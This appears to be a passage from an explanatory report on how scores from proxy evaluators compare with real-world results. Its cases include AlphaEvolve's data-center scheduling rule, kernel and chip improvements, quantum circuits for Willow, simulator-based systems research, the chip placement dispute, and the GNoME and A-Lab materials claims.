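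## From evaluator scores to deployed performance

Only a few designs that scored well on a proxy evaluator have since gone into use or through a fuller test, so people could compare the score with the performance they wanted. The organizations that made the designs did most of the measuring.

### Google's data-center scheduling rule

Google's data centers use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, so any idle processors it has are stranded. The task resembles bin packing, except that each job has two sizes, the processing power and the memory it needs.

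Borg first works out which machines are able to run a job and then ranks them. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for the ranking. If the job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processors and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the machine with the highest score gets the job, subject to Borg's other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 if *c* and *m* are equal and to more otherwise, so the formula favors machines on which the job uses up both resources in the same proportion. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

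| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 processors, 8 GB |
| 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 | 2 processors, 56 GB |
| 16 processors, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 14 processors, 56 GB |

The second machine scores worst because it would have plenty of memory left but hardly any processors to use it. Between the two balanced machines, the formula picks the emptier one, unlike best fit, which picks the fuller one.

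The proxy evaluator was a simulator that replayed snapshots of past workloads and capacity. Google then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the rule then in production, and released it to all its data centers. Measurements after the release showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the formula had been in production for more than a year.

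This is the closest published case to a complete test of a proxy. Google says the later measurements confirmed the simulator's results. But it has published only the measured figure, not the simulator's prediction, so outsiders can't tell whether the simulator was nearly exact or only right that the new rule was better. Google also doesn't explain in its published description how it separated the rule's effect from other changes in its workloads.

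The formula ranks only machines that Borg has already approved, so a bad formula could have wasted capacity but couldn't have sent a job to a machine without room for it. FunSearch's cap set skeleton gives the same kind of protection. Google also preferred the formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because engineers can read and debug a single line.

### Faster kernels and a smaller circuit

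For some other changes, Google could measure speed directly. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation on an AI chip. The kernel that multiplies large matrices for Google's Gemini models divides them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tile size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The tile size affects only the order of the work, so a poor choice slows the kernel without changing its result. The matrix shapes came from real users of the kernel. Half of them guided the search, and the other half were held out for testing.

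The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. If that means the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the kernel accounted for only about 4% of training time. A score can therefore measure one part of a system exactly and still be a poor guide to how much the whole system improves. Google doesn't explain whether it timed complete training runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share of training time.

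AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use. Novikov and colleagues report a speedup of up to 32.5%. During the search, the evaluator compared each new version's outputs with the original's on random inputs. This checked only some inputs, so human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

In the fourth change, AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU. For example, the sum of two numbers from 0 to 7 is at most 14, which fits into four binary digits, so a circuit that carries a fifth digit wastes area and power. The new circuit had to pass verification that it still computed the same function, and TPU designers also checked it. Google then included it in an upcoming chip.

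The saving in the finished chip may be close to zero, though. The software that turns a circuit description into a physical design independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so it would probably have removed those bits anyway. An evaluator that measured area and power at the early stage would have counted the full gain. Google presents the case as evidence that AlphaEvolve can improve a design early in the process, which is a more modest claim than saying it produced a better chip.

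### AlphaEvolve's first year

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published an account of AlphaEvolve's first-year achievements. By then, Google was regularly using it to design TPUs, and one circuit it proposed had gone into the next generation of the chips. The account also lists many other gains.

| Where | Reported gain | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less data written to storage per request | Google's own system; no statement of whether in production or in tests |
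| DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | Accuracy of a model |
| Power grids | Model finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | Solutions to a mathematical problem, not the operation of a grid |
| Natural disasters | 5% more accurate risk predictions over 20 categories | Accuracy of a model |
| Klarna, payments | Training of one model twice as fast | Customer's claim |
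| FM Logistic, transport | Routes 10.4% more efficient, over 15,000 km saved a year | Customer's claim |
| Schrödinger, chemistry software | About four times the speed in training and using a model | Customer's claim |

Even a correct benchmark gain can bring less practical benefit than it suggests. The power-grid model now produces usable answers far more often, which reduces the need for corrections afterwards. But whether an electricity company would save money depends on how good those answers are and how the company runs its grid. A sequencing company may benefit from fewer errors, but the manager quoted in the account says only that better data "might enable" the discovery of mutations that cause disease.

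If FM Logistic's two figures describe the same routes, those routes total about 144,000 km a year, roughly what one or two long-distance trucks cover. It is unclear from the customer's account whether trucks or workers actually travelled the shorter routes or whether a program calculated the saving.

Nearly every figure comes from Google or a company that works with it, without a description of the measurement method. Google also has a commercial reason to select successes, since it sells AlphaEvolve to businesses. The figures may still be accurate, because a company that pays for its own computing has good reason to measure changes to its data centers carefully, though it has less reason to check the numbers in a press release. But the figures can't show how often a high score failed to carry over to deployment, because the account lists no failures.

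### Circuits for the Willow processor

One of the account's most prominent claims is that AlphaEvolve found circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor with ten times lower error than conventionally optimized ones. The experiment's paper shows that the tenfold improvement came from a simulation on ordinary computers, not from a measurement on the chip.

In *Quantum computation of molecular geometry via many-body nuclear spin echoes*, Zhang, Cortiñas and colleagues (2025) used nuclear magnetic resonance to estimate a molecule's shape. They let a disturbance spread from one atomic nucleus to the others, disturbed some distant nuclei, and then reversed the spread. The strength of the returning signal depends on the distances between the nuclei, so they calculated the signal for nine candidate models of the molecule and picked the one that best matched the measurement. The computation this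 takes on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the number of nuclei, so they also ran it on the quantum processor Willow.

In the molecule, all the nuclei influence one another at once, but a quantum circuit applies these influences in turn. The standard approximation divides time into short steps and applies every influence once per step. Shorter steps are more accurate but require more gates, and each gate adds noise. AlphaEvolve started from this approximation and evolved a program that writes the circuits.

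The evaluator simulated 15-qubit circuits on an ordinary computer and compared their signals with exact answers the researchers had calculated in advance. The average error fell from 10.4% to 0.82%, and the circuits stayed within the permitted number of gates. Both figures measure the error that would remain on a perfect quantum computer.

Willow isn't perfect, and its noise caused a larger error. Even after the researchers had corrected for noise, the chip's signals differed from an exact simulation of the same circuits by about 0.05, on a scale where 0.82% is 0.0082. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

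- evolved circuits: √(0.05² + 0.0082²) ≈ 0.051
- starting circuits: √(0.05² + 0.104²) ≈ 0.115

So AlphaEvolve would have cut the total error on the chip by a little more than half, assuming the starting circuits had the same noise. This way of combining errors is only approximate, but it worked reasonably well for a smaller molecule in the same paper. There, errors of 0.035 from the approximation and 0.050 from the chip gave a predicted total of 0.061, compared with a measured total of 0.058.

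The researchers ultimately wanted to measure the angle between two rings of atoms. Willow gave 40 ± 3 degrees. A classical simulation that used more of the measured data gave 41.5 ± 0.2 degrees, and a separate laboratory method agreed with both. The evolved circuits were therefore good enough for the real task, although the classical simulation was more precise.

The May 2026 account suggests that this work points towards algorithms that outperform classical computers, but the evaluator can't guide the search beyond what classical computers can do, because it needs one to compute the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report that the evolved programs often fail outside the range of conditions they were scored on. They hope instead to reuse ideas they could identify in the code, such as leaving out gates that can't affect the measurement.

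### Simulators in systems research

Computer systems researchers often test ideas in simulators before trying them on real machines. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied program search, mainly with OpenEvolve, to 11 computer systems problems. They mostly used simulators, because a real system's code is often too long for a language model's prompt and a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster. Most searches took a few hours and cost at most $20.

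The four problems they describe in detail show what a simulator can leave out. One is to order a batch of database transactions so that it finishes as early as possible. The order matters because transactions that need the same data must wait for one another. In the simulator, every operation takes one unit of time. In a real database, reading a value from memory can be thousands of times as fast as fetching it from a disk, so the schedule that is shortest in the simulator may not be the shortest in seconds.

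The best program shortened the schedules by 34% compared with a published method. That method has to decide quickly and without full knowledge of the transactions, while the new program can examine the whole batch and has no time limit. In a single pass over 500 transactions, it tries each transaction in each position, evaluating 250,000 schedules. The score measures only the length of the resulting schedule and does not include planning time. Anyone who wanted to use the program would have to check whether the shorter schedules save more time than the planning takes.

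The second problem is the expert-balancing task described earlier, in which half of the score depends on how fast the balancing program runs. The task's simulator is 168 lines long. The evolved program balanced as well as an unpublished program from a leading AI company and ran in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6. If a company rebalanced every ten minutes, that difference would be less than 0.003% of each interval. The balance affects every request between runs, but it did not improve, and the busiest chip still had about one and a half times the average load.

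For the third problem, the program reorders the rows and columns of a table before a language model reads it. The model can reuse earlier work when a prompt begins the same way as the previous one, and the evaluator counts how much of the text it can reuse. Cheng and colleagues use this hit rate as a proxy for cost and delay. They combine it with the running time *t* of the reordering program in the score

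0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 × 1/(1 + *t*).

If *t* is in seconds, cutting it from 3 to 1 raises the score as much as increasing the hit rate by 25 percentage points. That seems out of proportion, because a language model can take hours to read a large table, so saving two seconds would hardly matter. The winning program reordered tables about three times as fast as the published method, with a similar hit rate.

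The fourth problem is to finish a job by a deadline on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. The simulator replays records of when such machines were available, so it can't show what would happen if many customers adopted the same policy and competed for them. The search used 30% of the records, and the final score was computed on all of them, including that 30%, so it wasn't a clean held-out test.

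A follow-up by the same group shows that gains can shrink even inside a simulator. The first paper reported only its best run, and for jobs that may move between regions, that run's policy cost 26% less than a hand-tuned one. In the follow-up, Cheng and colleagues ran each of the six pairings of three search systems and two language models three times, and the average costs were 12% to 14% below the hand-tuned policy's. For jobs that stay in one region, four of the six pairings cost more than the best human policy, and the best pairing cost 6% less.

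None of the four cases went on to a live system. Performance is easy to verify on the real system, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to build simulators that are faithful and also need few resources to run.

### The chip placement dispute

Chip design has used proxies for longer, and one of them has caused a bitter dispute. A chip contains large blocks, such as memory, and up to millions of small cells. Designers place the blocks first, then the cells, then the wires, and software can calculate the chip's speed, power use and area only after that. The process can take many hours, which is too slow for a search that tries thousands of layouts.

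In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning could place a chip's blocks in under six hours and match or beat human experts. They trained it on a quickly computed score that combined estimates of wire length, wiring congestion and component density. Google has used the method for several generations of its TPU chips.

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego published an assessment of the code Google had released, and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method, generally did better. They also found that the quick score poorly predicted the quality of the finished chip. Google's team replied in 2024 that the researchers had not run the method as published. The team said they had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method relies on, used far less computing, stopped before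 training had finished, and tested on older types of chips.

The reply raises legitimate doubts about how well the critics reproduced the method, but those doubts don't show that the proxy predicts chip quality. The layouts of Google's own chips are confidential, so outsiders can't settle either question by measuring them.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) examined the proxy more generally in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. They took layouts of 20 circuits from six automated methods, not including Google's, through the entire design process with open-source software, and compared the results with the software's own placement method. The table gives three of their averages, scaled so that the software's own method is 1 and lower values are better. Total lateness is the sum of how late signals arrive on every path that misses the deadline set by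 the chip's clock.

| Method | Wire length between blocks (proxy) | Wire length in the finished design | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 0.978 |

MaskPlace had the worst proxy score of the six and the least lateness, while AutoDMP had the shortest wires in the finished design and the most lateness. Six averages are too few to establish a pattern, but Wang and colleagues also found only weak correlations between the proxy and the final measures across individual designs.

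Wire length between blocks is a poor proxy for chip performance for two reasons. First, it ignores all the small cells and predicts the final wire length badly, whereas an estimate made after the cells are placed predicts it very well. Second, the final wire length is itself a poor guide to timing, because timing depends on the slowest paths, not the total. For example, four connections might have lengths of 3, 3, 3 and 3 in one layout and 1, 1, 1 and 6 in another. If a signal can travel a distance of only 4 per clock tick, the first layout works and the second fails, even though the second has less wire.

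On one processor design, AutoDMP's layout had 17% less wire than the layout from the software's own method but more than three times the total lateness, while MaskPlace's had 15% more wire and 59% less lateness. Wang and colleagues attribute AutoDMP's lateness partly to the later repair stage, which added fewer of the small amplifiers that speed up slow connections. A commercial design tool might have repaired the layout better, so the open-source results may exaggerate the gap for companies that use such tools.

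### Predicted materials

In materials science, the target is a new compound that someone can make, and ideally use, and confirming that takes a laboratory. A computer can estimate the energy of a crystal that nobody has made. The crystal counts as stable if no other combination of the same elements in the same proportions has lower energy. The calculation usually assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero.

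Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its GNoME project had found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. About 380,000 of them were also stable when compared with one another. Other researchers had independently made 736 of these. That is encouraging, but it is only about 0.2% of the 380,000, and the 736 may not be representative because chemists don't choose what to make at random. Two materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara later looked through the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries contained rare radioactive elements.

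A paper published at the same time as the GNoME paper reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software had picked the targets by their calculated stability. Software also decided whether each attempt had succeeded, by analyzing how the resulting powder scattered X-rays, so the count of 41 came from an automatic evaluator.

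Chemists at Princeton University and University College London reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new material. They judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms. For example, where a prediction puts two metals in alternating positions, the metals in the real powder may be mixed at random over those positions, which gives a known alloy. The two X-ray patterns can differ by only a few faint peaks, and the automated analysis missed such differences.

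The A-Lab's leader defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that a person could analyze the diffraction patterns better. The robots did mix and heat powders without help, but the defense doesn't restore the count of new materials, which depends on the analysis. The stability calculation also contributed to the problem because it covered only ordered crystals, not the disordered ones that formed in the furnace.

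### Narrowing the gap

The most direct remedy is to score candidates on the real system, as Google did with the matrix kernel. This is practical when a run takes seconds and a failure harms nobody, but not for most searches over chip layouts, drugs and database engines, where a single measurement can take hours or months.

Where a proxy is unavoidable, designers can check how well it predicts the target before starting a long search. They measure a few dozen varied designs both ways and calculate the correlation *r*, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. If both measures follow bell curves, a design that scores *z* standard deviations above average on the proxy is expected to score *r* × *z* standard deviations above average on the target. The best of 10,000 random designs scores about 3.85 standard deviations above average on the proxy, so its expected advantage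 on the target is about 3.5 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 1.2 if it is 0.3.

The real figure can be worse because a search doesn't sample at random and may reach designs unlike any in the check, where the relationship no longer holds. So it makes sense to repeat the check on the highest-scoring designs partway through the search. A consistent error does less harm. If a simulator overstates every saving by two percentage points, the search still picks the right design, and only the published saving is wrong.

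A staged release limits the damage when a proxy fails. Google's scheduling rule went from the simulator to recent workloads and then to production. A more cautious release would first give the new rule to a random half of the machine groups and compare both halves over the same weeks, so that a change in demand affects them equally. Detecting a small gain this way takes many groups. Suppose the share of stranded capacity varies between groups with a standard deviation of two percentage points. To measure a difference of 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.2, the company needs about 200 groups with each rule. Few organizations have that many, which is one reason outsiders can rarely check such claims.

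When an evaluator's score diverges from the target, someone has to revise the evaluator. For table reordering, the follow-up by Cheng and colleagues gives the hit rate a weight of 0.95 and the running time a weight of 0.05. Cutting the running time from 3 seconds to 1 is now worth as much as raising the hit rate by 1.3 percentage points, whereas previously it was worth 25 points. In chip placement, Wang and colleagues call for new proxies that track the finished chip's speed, power and area more closely. Such a proxy would have to account for the slowest paths.

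Deployed performance can also diverge from the evaluator's score after a successful release. Google evolved its scheduling rule on snapshots of past workloads, and jobs that train AI models may need processors and memory in different proportions from the jobs in those snapshots. Several years later, the rule may no longer recover the 0.7% measured in its first year, so Google has to keep measuring and, if the figure falls, run the search again on newer data.
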